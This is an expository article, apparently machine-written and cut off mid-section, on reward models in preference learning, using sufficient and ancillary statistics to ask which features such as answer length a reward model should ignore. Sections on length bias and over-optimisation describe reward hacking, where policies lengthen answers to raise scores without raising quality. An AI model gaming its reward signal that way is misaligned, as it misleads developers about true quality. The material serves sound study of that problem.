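# What a reward model should ignore: sufficient and ancillary statistics applied to preference learning

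## Reward models, preference data and features that should not count

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot settle which of two explanations of a tenancy agreement is clearer. So developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and adjust a language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one stage of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

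Reward models often give higher scores for properties of a response that have little to do with its quality. Length is the most familiar example. Two concepts from classical statistics bear on what a reward model should ignore. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about a stated target. An ancillary statistic is a function of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown target.

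### From comparisons to scores

The training data are comparisons. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, often from the same language model, and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

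$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

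where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A three-point lead for the chosen response costs 0.05, equal scores cost 0.69, and a three-point lead for the rejected response costs 3.05, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. In the terms of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this is logistic regression on reward differences. The model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a number.

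Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent and show that they also lead to the same optimal language model. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. A bonus for every answer to a cooking question would do no harm, but rewarding an irrelevant property that varies among answers to the same prompt, such as length, would.

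### How the score shapes a language model

The policy is the language model that developers train or select to score well. In the reinforcement learning version of RLHF, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

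Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Lambert reports that it was still the most popular safeguard of its type in 2026.

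This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted. Raising a response's score by $\beta$ points multiplies its odds, relative to the other responses, by $e$, or about 2.7. The size of a score difference therefore matters as well as its sign. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

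In best-of-N selection, the language model produces N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence from the starting model as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 1.2 for eight samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so selection pressure grows slowly with N.

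Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute cheaply, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

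$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the score. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, which is fitted to the same comparisons and can make the same errors.

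### A reward model that counts words

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of such an error in *RRM*. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model that only counts words is right 80% of the time without using the prompt.

This shortcut lowers the training loss. If the model always scores the longer answer higher by a fixed amount, the loss is lowest when that amount is $\log 4$, about 1.4 points, which reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. Held-out pairs from the same source will show the same 80% accuracy, so an ordinary validation test won't reveal the shortcut.

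Real datasets are less lopsided, but length alone has still been a strong baseline. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer wins in three datasets. It won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (human comparisons of long answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack Exchange (answers with upvotes as the label) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Their trained reward models reached accuracies of 61.5%, 70% and 80%, respectively. On WebGPT, a language model with billions of parameters was less than six percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

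If we optimise a policy against the word counter, best-of-N returns the longest of the N answers. Reinforcement learning goes further. If each extra word adds 0.01 points and $\beta$ is 0.05, fifty extra words multiply an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The policy soon produces answers of a length that no rater compared, such as a two-thousand-word reply to a yes-or-no question. The 80% figure came from pairs of ordinary answers, so it may not hold for these.

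Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score under the reward model without raising true quality, which the reward model is supposed to measure. Over-optimisation, in the strict sense, is the stage at which further gains in score reduce true quality. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the effect in PPO training runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. These gains made up 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, and the rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

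They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and peaked at a target length. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, as judged by language models.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

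The judges may have liked length too, as the researchers acknowledge, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while answers from the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won more often than they lost. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and padding, so the easiest way to lengthen an answer was to write more descriptively. The models were small by present standards, and the numbers are of historical interest. Still, the experiment suggests that although length is a poor measure of quality, training a model to write longer answers can improve them somewhat under the right constraint.

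Human judgement is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against those smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it peaks at $d = a/2b$. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO-type training too, with smaller models relying more on simple features such as length.

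In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. More data therefore helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. Their bound also implies that $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

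Gold-model experiments are of limited use for studying spurious features because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines true quality. Its labels therefore have no systematic errors, and reward hacking in these experiments comes from limited data and imperfect fitting. Human raters have biases, and training on more of their comparisons would only make the reward model reproduce those biases more faithfully.

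### What raters prefer, what developers want, what the model has learned

A rater's choice is a judgement made under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Raters also disagree with one another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling their comparisons produces one score that depends on who compared what and on the loss function that combined the results, rather than a neutral "human preference".

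True quality is whatever the developer intends the reward model to measure, and raters' choices are evidence about it. Companies write instructions for raters, and some publish specifications of how their models should behave, but Lambert notes that outsiders have few ways to check how a specification translates into data collection.

What the reward model has learned can differ from both. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets, and compared its predictions for pairs inside and outside the training subset. In a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, the identity of the chatbot that wrote an answer influenced the reward models' performance most. Raters did tend to like some chatbots more than others, but a chatbot's identity is a poor guide to whether a particular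 answer is good. On unseen pairs, the reward models also gave too much weight to length and to compliance with the request.

Whether a reward model is wrong to favor long answers depends on why raters chose them and what the developer wants. Raters may have chosen long answers because they contained more facts, while the reward model learned to score word count, a failure of learning that better data could correct. Or raters may like length for its own sake, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly but still gives the developer the wrong score. A developer who wants thorough answers might see no fault in favoring long ones. Accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only how often the reward model agrees with the raters.

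A spurious feature is a property of a response that predicts preference in the training data but is not part of true quality. This definition depends on the developer's target, and it does not specify precisely what it would mean for a score to ignore such a feature. Can classical statistics provide a way to define which features a reward model should be insensitive to, and in what sense? If so, does that definition lead to methods that work?

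Researchers who study reward models rarely use statistical vocabulary. Liu and colleagues do use the term "sufficient statistic", citing a standard textbook, for the parts of a response pair that determine the label, but they base their argument on a causal diagram. Aouad and colleagues reason about how much information comparisons carry. No method for training reward models seems to start from ancillarity. Because most researchers in the field write about causes or information, describing their methods in terms of sufficient and ancillary statistics usually means interpreting them in a way that their inventors did not.

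## Sufficient statistics: what can be discarded without losing information

The statistician Ronald Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, wrote that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". A few numbers should replace a great many, and they should keep all the information relevant to the question. A statistic, in this vocabulary, is any quantity computed from the data, and a parameter is an unknown number that governs how the data arise. Fisher's criterion of sufficiency holds when no other statistic from the same sample adds anything about the parameter. In symbols, a statistic $T$ is sufficient for $\theta$ if

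$$P_\theta\big(D = d \mid T(D) = t\big) \text{ does not depend on } \theta,$$

where $D$ is the whole data set. Once we know $T$, the remaining detail in the data has the same distribution whatever the parameter is.

### Ten ratings of one answer

Ten people say whether an answer is acceptable. Each says yes with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others, and seven say yes. Any particular sequence of seven yeses and three noes has probability $p^7(1-p)^3$. There are 120 such sequences, so the probability of seven yeses in total is $120\,p^7(1-p)^3$. Dividing the first probability by the second shows that, given seven yeses, each sequence has probability $1/120$, whatever the value of $p$.

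The count is therefore sufficient for $p$. Someone who lost the rating sheet but remembered the count of seven yeses could write down seven yeses and three noes in random order, and the new sheet would be as good as the original for learning about $p$.

Not every count is sufficient. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of counting only the yeses immediately followed by another yes. Ten noes in a row score zero, and so does a sheet that alternates between yes and no. The two sheets are equally probable if $p$ is 0.5, but the alternating sheet is 1,024 times as probable if $p$ is 0.8. Which sheet occurred is therefore strong evidence about $p$, and this count discards it. The loss from an insufficient statistic can also be modest. In Fisher's example, an estimate of the spread of normally distributed measurements based on the average absolute deviation needs 14%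 more observations to match one based on squared deviations.

Checking the definition directly is laborious. The factorisation theorem, which Jerzy Neyman first gave in 1935, according to the MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), offers a shortcut. Under mild conditions, $T$ is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

$$f_\theta(d) = g\big(T(d), \theta\big)\, h(d),$$

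so that the parameter meets the data only through $T$. For discrete data the reason is short. Among data sets with the same value of $T$, the factor $g$ is identical and cancels, which leaves each with conditional probability proportional to $h(d)$. For the ten ratings, $g$ is $p^s(1-p)^{10-s}$, with $s$ the number of yeses, and $h$ is 1. Every one of the 120 orders favors $p = 0.8$ over $p = 0.5$ by the same factor, about 1.7.

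Whether the total is sufficient depends on the statistical model. If the first five raters were lawyers and the last five were tenants, and the two groups approved at different rates, we would need a count for each group. Fisher treated the choice of model as a separate problem for the practical statistician, which no theorem about sufficiency can solve.

The full sheet of ratings is also a sufficient statistic, and so is the pair of counts for the first and last five raters when all ten approve at the same rate, but both retain more detail than the total. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, defined a minimal sufficient statistic as one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. In most ordinary problems, it has the same value for two data sets exactly when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on the parameter.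 Two sheets with seven yeses each have a ratio of 1, so they share a value. A sheet with seven and a sheet with six have a ratio of $p/(1-p)$, which varies with $p$, so the statistic must have different values for them.

### Sufficient for what?

Which information is relevant depends on what we want to know. Fisher mentioned tables of recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. One school of statisticians treated the proportion vaccinated as relevant, while others dismissed it.

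Reducing data is harder when nobody has yet decided what question it will be used to answer. A statistic preserves the best achievable average loss in every later decision problem if and only if it is sufficient. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (de Heide, 2026) gives a direct proof of this classical result for finitely many possible observations and parameter values. If no two observations have proportional probabilities across the parameter values, the only sufficient statistics are relabellings of the full data, so no compression is possible. A reward model developer who has not decided whether length matters therefore cannot safely discard it. De Heide notes that coarser summaries may be enough if we accept approximate answers or restrict the decisions in advance.

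In preference learning, the target could be the unknown parameters of the preference model, the label a rater gives, or true quality. These targets lead to very different conclusions about what a reward model may ignore.

**The preference parameters.** Take a fixed list of responses to one prompt, each with an unknown score $\lambda_i$, and let raters compare them in pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of all the results is

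$$\prod_{\text{comparisons}} \frac{e^{\lambda_{\text{winner}}}}{e^{\lambda_i}+e^{\lambda_j}} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i w_i \lambda_i\big)}{\prod_{\text{comparisons}} \big(e^{\lambda_i}+e^{\lambda_j}\big)},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins for response $i$. The denominator depends only on which responses met, so by the factorisation theorem the win totals are sufficient for the scores, given the schedule of comparisons. We can forget who beat whom.

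The converse also holds. If comparisons are independent given the responses' strengths, and win totals are sufficient for those strengths, then the win probabilities must have the Bradley-Terry form. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents a 1963 argument for this by Bühlmann and Huber. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing all three results still leaves each response with one win, so if win totals are sufficient, the two cycles must be equally probable. Under Bradley-Terry with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, each cycle has a probability of 6.4%. This equality holds for every trio only if the win probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form.

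A reward model uses features of the text so that it can score responses it has never seen. If the score is a weighted sum of these features, then given the pairs that raters saw, the sufficient statistic for the weights is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features, summed over all comparisons. When word count is a feature, one entry in this total is how many more words the chosen responses contain than the rejected ones. The total discards many details, such as the order of the comparisons, but it keeps this difference in length. Neural reward models are not weighted sums of fixed features, and in general they have no such short summary. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, note that outside the exponential family of distributions, the size of a sufficient statistic almost always has to grow with the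 amount of data.

**The label.** Here the data are a prompt and two responses, and the target is the rater's choice $C$, which equals 1 if the rater prefers $y_1$. A summary $T$ of the text is sufficient for the label if

$$P(C = 1 \mid x, y_1, y_2) = P(C = 1 \mid T).$$

The target is now a random outcome instead of a fixed parameter. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) also uses this version of sufficiency. According to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), machine learning researchers often assert that a useful representation of an input should be a minimal sufficient statistic of that input for the label. The "sufficient statistics" of Liu and colleagues are also of this kind.

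The minimal sufficient statistic for the label is the preference probability $P(C=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2)$. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) gives a short proof of the general result. The probability is sufficient because once we know that raters choose $y_1$ 73% of the time, no detail of the text changes that 73%. It is minimal because we can compute it from any other sufficient summary. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) proves sufficiency for an ideal classifier, meaning that the label is independent of every feature of the input given the classifier's predicted probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model the preference probability is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, so the difference in scores is also a minimal sufficient statistic.

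Now suppose that raters really do like length, and that the score behind their choices is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + 0.005\,L(y),$$

where $q$ is true quality and $L$ is the number of words. Between two equally good answers, raters choose one that is 200 words longer 73% of the time. They choose just as often an answer that is one point better and no longer. The minimal sufficient statistic has the same value for both pairs, so it merges an advantage in length with an advantage in quality. A score that ignored length would give 50% for the pair of equally good answers. In that pair, knowing which answer is longer supplies 0.16 bits of information about the label, and a length-blind score would lose all of it. If sufficiency for the label is the goal, removing length is a mistake.

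This kind of sufficiency does exclude some errors. If raters choose long answers only for the facts in them, padding leaves the preference probability unchanged, and an ideal reward model would not reward it. That ideal is harder to reach with finite data. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) notes that a typical data set contains each example once, with one label, so each pair's observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%. The model can arrive at a figure like 73% only by pooling pairs that it treats as similar, and if it pools them by word count, it will get the wrong probabilities.

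Compression does not avoid the problem. The information bottleneck, which Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei survey, looks for a representation $Z$ of an input $X$ that minimises

$$I(Z;X) - \kappa\, I(Z;C).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty for losing information about the label. A very large $\kappa$ recovers the minimal sufficient statistic. A smaller $\kappa$ discards more, based on how well each part of the input predicts the label. If length predicts the label strongly and accuracy predicts it weakly, heavy compression could remove accuracy first.

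A summary of the prompt and response is sufficient for true quality if nothing else in the text bears on quality once we know the summary. This is the kind of sufficiency that determines what a reward model should ignore. If the prompt and response completely fix the quality of an answer, the minimal sufficient statistic is the quality itself. This result is not very useful in practice, because computing the statistic requires the quantity that the reward model is supposed to estimate.

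If the text leaves some uncertainty about quality, the minimal summary is the full probability distribution of quality given the text, by the same proof as before. That distribution can still depend on length, because a property that isn't part of true quality can be evidence of it. For example, someone who cannot check an answer about tenancy law might reasonably take a detailed explanation as weak evidence that the writer knows the subject.

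When would the label be a good enough substitute for true quality? *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* also shows that a hidden variable and an observed one share a minimal sufficient statistic under two conditions. The input must affect the observed variable only through the hidden one, and it must be possible to work backwards from the distribution of the observed variable to that of the hidden one. If raters chose according to $\sigma(q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2))$, both conditions would hold for the difference in quality, and the preference probability would recover it exactly. With a taste for length, the preference probability recovers

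$$q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2) + 0.005\,\big(L(y_1)-L(y_2)\big).$$

Nobody observes $q$ separately, so without further assumptions comparisons cannot show how much of this sum is quality and how much is rater bias.

### A prompt term that cancels exactly

There is one unwanted quantity that classical theory does remove completely. Suppose users see single responses and either approve of them or not, as with a thumbs-up button, and that

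$$P(A = 1 \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(b(x) + r(x,y)\big).$$

The term $b(x)$ describes how readily users approve of any answer to the prompt. It might be high when the prompt asks for a pancake recipe and low when it asks for tomorrow's share prices. Statisticians call such a term a nuisance parameter, because it affects the data but is not what they want to estimate.

Take two responses to the same prompt and assume that the approvals $a_1$ and $a_2$, each 0 or 1, are independent. Writing $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores, their joint probability is

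$$\frac{e^{(a_1+a_2)\,b(x)}\; e^{a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2}}{\big(1+e^{b(x)+r_1}\big)\big(1+e^{b(x)+r_2}\big)}.$$

For given scores, the prompt term meets the approvals only through $a_1+a_2$, so the number of approvals is sufficient for $b(x)$. By the definition of sufficiency, conditioning on that number must remove $b(x)$. If there are two approvals or none, we know both outcomes already and learn nothing more from the conditional probability. If there is exactly one, the possibilities are that $y_1$ received it, with probability proportional to $e^{b(x)+r_1}$, or that $y_2$ did, with probability proportional to $e^{b(x)+r_2}$. Hence

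$$P(a_1 = 1 \mid a_1+a_2 = 1) = \frac{e^{b(x)+r_1}}{e^{b(x)+r_1}+e^{b(x)+r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the cancellation for a response $y_1$ that scores one point more than $y_2$, with $r_1=1$ and $r_2=0$.

| Prompt term $b(x)$ | Users approve $y_1$ | Users approve $y_2$ | Exactly one approval | Approval goes to $y_1$, given exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
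| −3 | 12% | 5% | 16% | 73% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 6% | 73% |

The derivation comes from educational testing, where Georg Rasch modelled the chance of passing a test as a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues credit David Andrich (1978) with linking this model to Bradley-Terry: if exactly one of two candidates passes a test, the probability that the stronger candidate passed does not depend on the test's difficulty. In the reward-model version, the prompt replaces the test and the responses replace the candidates.

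Andersen (1970) turned the device into a general method for problems where every new group of observations brings its own nuisance parameter. The method maximises the likelihood conditional on minimal sufficient statistics for those parameters, and Andersen proved that in regular cases the estimates converge on the true values. Chamberlain, in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, points out that joint maximum likelihood, which estimates the nuisance parameters along with the others, is generally inconsistent when the number of groups grows but each group stays small. A developer with many prompts and two responses to each has data of this kind.

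We can calculate the size of the error in a simple case. Let $y_1$ lead $y_2$ by the same $\delta$ points on every prompt, and fit $\delta$ together with a separate $b(x)$ for each prompt. Pairs with two approvals or none don't affect the estimate, because an extreme $b(x)$ fits them perfectly. For a pair with one approval, the best-fitting $b(x)$ places the two responses at $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$. The pair then contributes $\sigma(\delta/2)^2$ to the likelihood if $y_1$ received the approval and $\sigma(-\delta/2)^2$ if $y_2$ did. The fit therefore matches $\sigma(\hat\delta/2)$ to the share of these pairs that $y_1$ wins. That share tends to $\sigma(\delta)$, so the estimate tends to $2\delta$. A true lead of one point is estimated as two, and the predicted win rate rises from 73% to 88%. The ranking is still correct, but a policy trained on these scores would behave as if the KL penalty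 had been halved.

Conditioning avoids this error but discards data. In the table, the easy prompt yields a usable pair only 6% of the time. Pfanzagl, in *On the Consistency of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, found a condition on the sequence of nuisance parameters in the Rasch model that guarantees convergence; without it, no estimator converges. A stream of ever easier prompts, on which users approve of almost everything, would presumably violate this condition eventually.

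The same step can turn single ratings into comparisons. In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) randomly pair the items that each user rated and keep only the pairs with different ratings. The resulting comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and don't depend on the user's leniency. Using each rating in at most one pair keeps the comparisons independent but loses some information, so Yang and Ma also average the estimates over several random pairings. A developer with thumbs-up data could similarly pair responses that the same person rated for the same prompt.

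The exactness depends on the logistic curve. Magnac (2004), in *Panel Binary Variables and Sufficiency*, worked out which distributions of random variation make the sum of two yes-or-no outcomes sufficient for the group's term, and many do not. If approval follows the normal curve instead, the response with the one-point lead gets the only approval 84% of the time when $b(x)$ is 0 and 95% of the time when $b(x)$ is 2. The prompt term must also be added to the score. If some prompts stretch the differences between answers, so that the approval probability is $\sigma(b(x)+c(x)\,r(x,y))$, conditioning removes $b(x)$ but leaves $c(x)$ in place. The derivation also assumes that raters approve or reject each answer separately, which a rater who must pick one of two answers does not do. It gives one way the Bradley-Terry formula could arise, and Hamilton and colleagues list more than twenty others.

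Even under these assumptions, conditioning removes only what adds the same amount to both scores, such as the difficulty of the prompt or a polite opening sentence that both answers share. The length term from the earlier example, $0.005\,(L(y_1)-L(y_2))$, remains, along with the difference in quality.

Under the additive model, keeping only pairs of equal length would cancel the raters' taste for length in the same way, but it would also remove all evidence about how the score should change with length. A reward model could add any bonus per word without changing its predictions on those pairs, so the training loss would not push that bonus towards zero.

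## Ancillary statistics: why an uninformative feature may still matter

If a feature of an answer tells us nothing about the answer's quality, it seems safe for a reward model to ignore it. Such a feature is ancillary. In symbols, a statistic $A$ is ancillary for a parameter $\theta$ if, for every value $a$,

$$P_\theta(A = a) \text{ does not depend on } \theta.$$

Someone who sees only $A$ learns nothing about $\theta$. When the target is true quality instead of a fixed parameter, the definition requires the feature to have the same distribution among good answers as among bad ones.

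Fisher introduced the term "ancillary statistic" in 1925. Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, describe the idea as the dual of sufficiency. An ancillary statistic has a distribution that does not depend on $\theta$, whereas with a sufficient statistic, it is the conditional distribution of the rest of the data that does not depend on $\theta$. A reward model should not ignore a feature just because it is ancillary, though the definition seems to suggest that it should, and statisticians have known the reason for decades.

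### Two measuring instruments

The standard counterexample comes from Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. A laboratory wants to measure an unknown quantity $\theta$ and flips a fair coin to choose between two instruments. It then takes one reading, knowing which instrument it used. Readings from both instruments are normally distributed around $\theta$, but one instrument is far more precise. The choice of instrument is ancillary because its probability doesn't depend on $\theta$. But interpreting the reading sensibly still requires knowing which instrument produced it, since that determines how precise the reading is.

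*Ancillaries and Conditional Inference* (Fraser, 2004) restates the example with confidence intervals. The standard deviation is 100 for the crude instrument and 1 for the precise one. An analyst who takes the instrument into account reports the reading plus or minus 196 for the crude instrument and plus or minus 1.96 for the precise one. An analyst who only needs to be right 95% of the time across both instruments can report shorter intervals on average.

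| | Crude instrument | Precise instrument | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional interval | ±196 (covers $\theta$ 95% of the time) | ±1.96 (95%) | 198 |
| Interval chosen for short average length | ±164 (90%) | ±5 (almost 100%) | 169 |

The second analyst shortens the average interval by giving too little coverage on the crude instrument, where reducing coverage saves the most length, and more than enough on the precise one. Fraser imagines a consultant who advertises shorter 95% intervals on this basis. A client with a crude instrument would receive an interval that is right only 90% of the time. Cox thought that what might have happened with the other instrument is irrelevant to what we can learn from a particular reading.

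An ancillary statistic can also come from the measurements themselves. Suppose two raters mark an answer, and each mark is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a point of the true value $\theta$. The gap between the marks is ancillary because changing $\theta$ shifts both marks by the same amount. If the marks are 6.0 and 6.9, then $\theta$ must lie between 6.4 and 6.5. If both are 6.45, $\theta$ could be anywhere from 5.95 to 6.95. The midpoint is the same in both cases, but the gap shows that the first pair is ten times as precise.

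Ghosh, Reid and Fraser (2010), in *Ancillary Statistics*, give two closely related reasons for Fisher's advice to condition on ancillary statistics. The first is relevance, meaning that we should compare the data with other data that have the same ancillary value. The second is that conditioning can recover lost information. The midpoint of two marks is not sufficient by itself, but the midpoint and the gap between the marks are sufficient together, so conditioning on the gap recovers the information that the midpoint loses.

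In preference data, the rater corresponds to the instrument. Suppose a careful rater picks the better of two answers 95% of the time, a careless one picks it 60% of the time, and a coin flip decides who judges each pair. The rater's identity alone gives no information about which answer is better. But if the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, a vote from the careful rater raises the probability that the chosen answer is better to 95%, while a vote from the careless rater raises it only to 60%. Without knowing who voted, we would put it at 77.5% in both cases. If both raters judge the same pair and disagree, the careful rater is right with probability 93%, but a method that ignores identity treats the votes as a tie.

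The finished reward model does not receive the rater's identity as an input, and its scores should not depend on it. The rater's reliability still matters when developers fit the model, because it determines how much each comparison should count. The rater's identity is ancillary only if developers assign raters to comparisons at random. If they send the hardest comparisons to a careful rater, the rater's identity is evidence of how hard a comparison is.

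### Conditioning and its critics

Under the conditionality principle, we draw conclusions as if the ancillary statistic were fixed at its observed value. Statisticians have never fully agreed on this principle. B. L. Welch argued against conditioning in 1939 because it can reduce a test's power to detect an effect. Fraser replies with the kind of example Welch used, two measurements with uniform errors, like the marks above. If we choose 75% intervals to be as short as possible on average, a quarter of them contain no values.

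In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts the conditionality and sufficiency principles must also accept the likelihood principle. Under that principle, two results support the same conclusions whenever their likelihoods are proportional, even if the experiments had different designs. Standard significance tests violate it. *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013) recounts James Durbin's 1970 objection that the theorem fails if we may condition only on functions of a minimal sufficient statistic. In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (2026), Lincovil Curivil and Patriota trace the argument to chains of conditioning steps, and they checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. Two analyses may each be one step from the same experiment but more than one step from each other, so Birnbaum's conclusion requires the evidence to stay the same along the whole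 chain. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) concludes that the theorem therefore does not support the likelihood principle.

Randomisation causes a more practical difficulty. Developers may shuffle which answer appears first, so that a rater's habit of choosing the first one favors neither. The order is then ancillary. Lehmann and Scholz note that a strict reading of the principle would make us treat the order we drew as fixed, which defeats much of the purpose of shuffling.

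None of these disputes justifies ignoring everything that is ancillary. Even a statistician who rejects the conditionality principle would want to know which instrument produced the reading, because the intervals in both rows of the table depend on it.

### Prompts that ask for a certain length

A feature of the text itself, such as its length, can behave the same way as a rater's identity. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a short answer and half ask for a long one. Whichever length the prompt asks for, half the answers are short and half are long. An answer is good with probability 0.9 if its length matches the request and 0.1 otherwise. Good and bad answers are then equally common overall, and they are made up as follows.

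| Prompt asks for | Answer is | Share of good answers | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 45% | 5% |
| Short | Long | 5% | 45% |
| Long | Short | 5% | 45% |
| Long | Long | 45% | 5% |

Half of the good answers are long, and so are half of the bad ones. Length is therefore ancillary for quality, and learning that an answer is long leaves its chance of being good at 50%. The type of prompt is ancillary for the same reason. But knowing both moves the probability to 90% or 10%, which provides 0.53 of the one bit needed to determine whether the answer is good.

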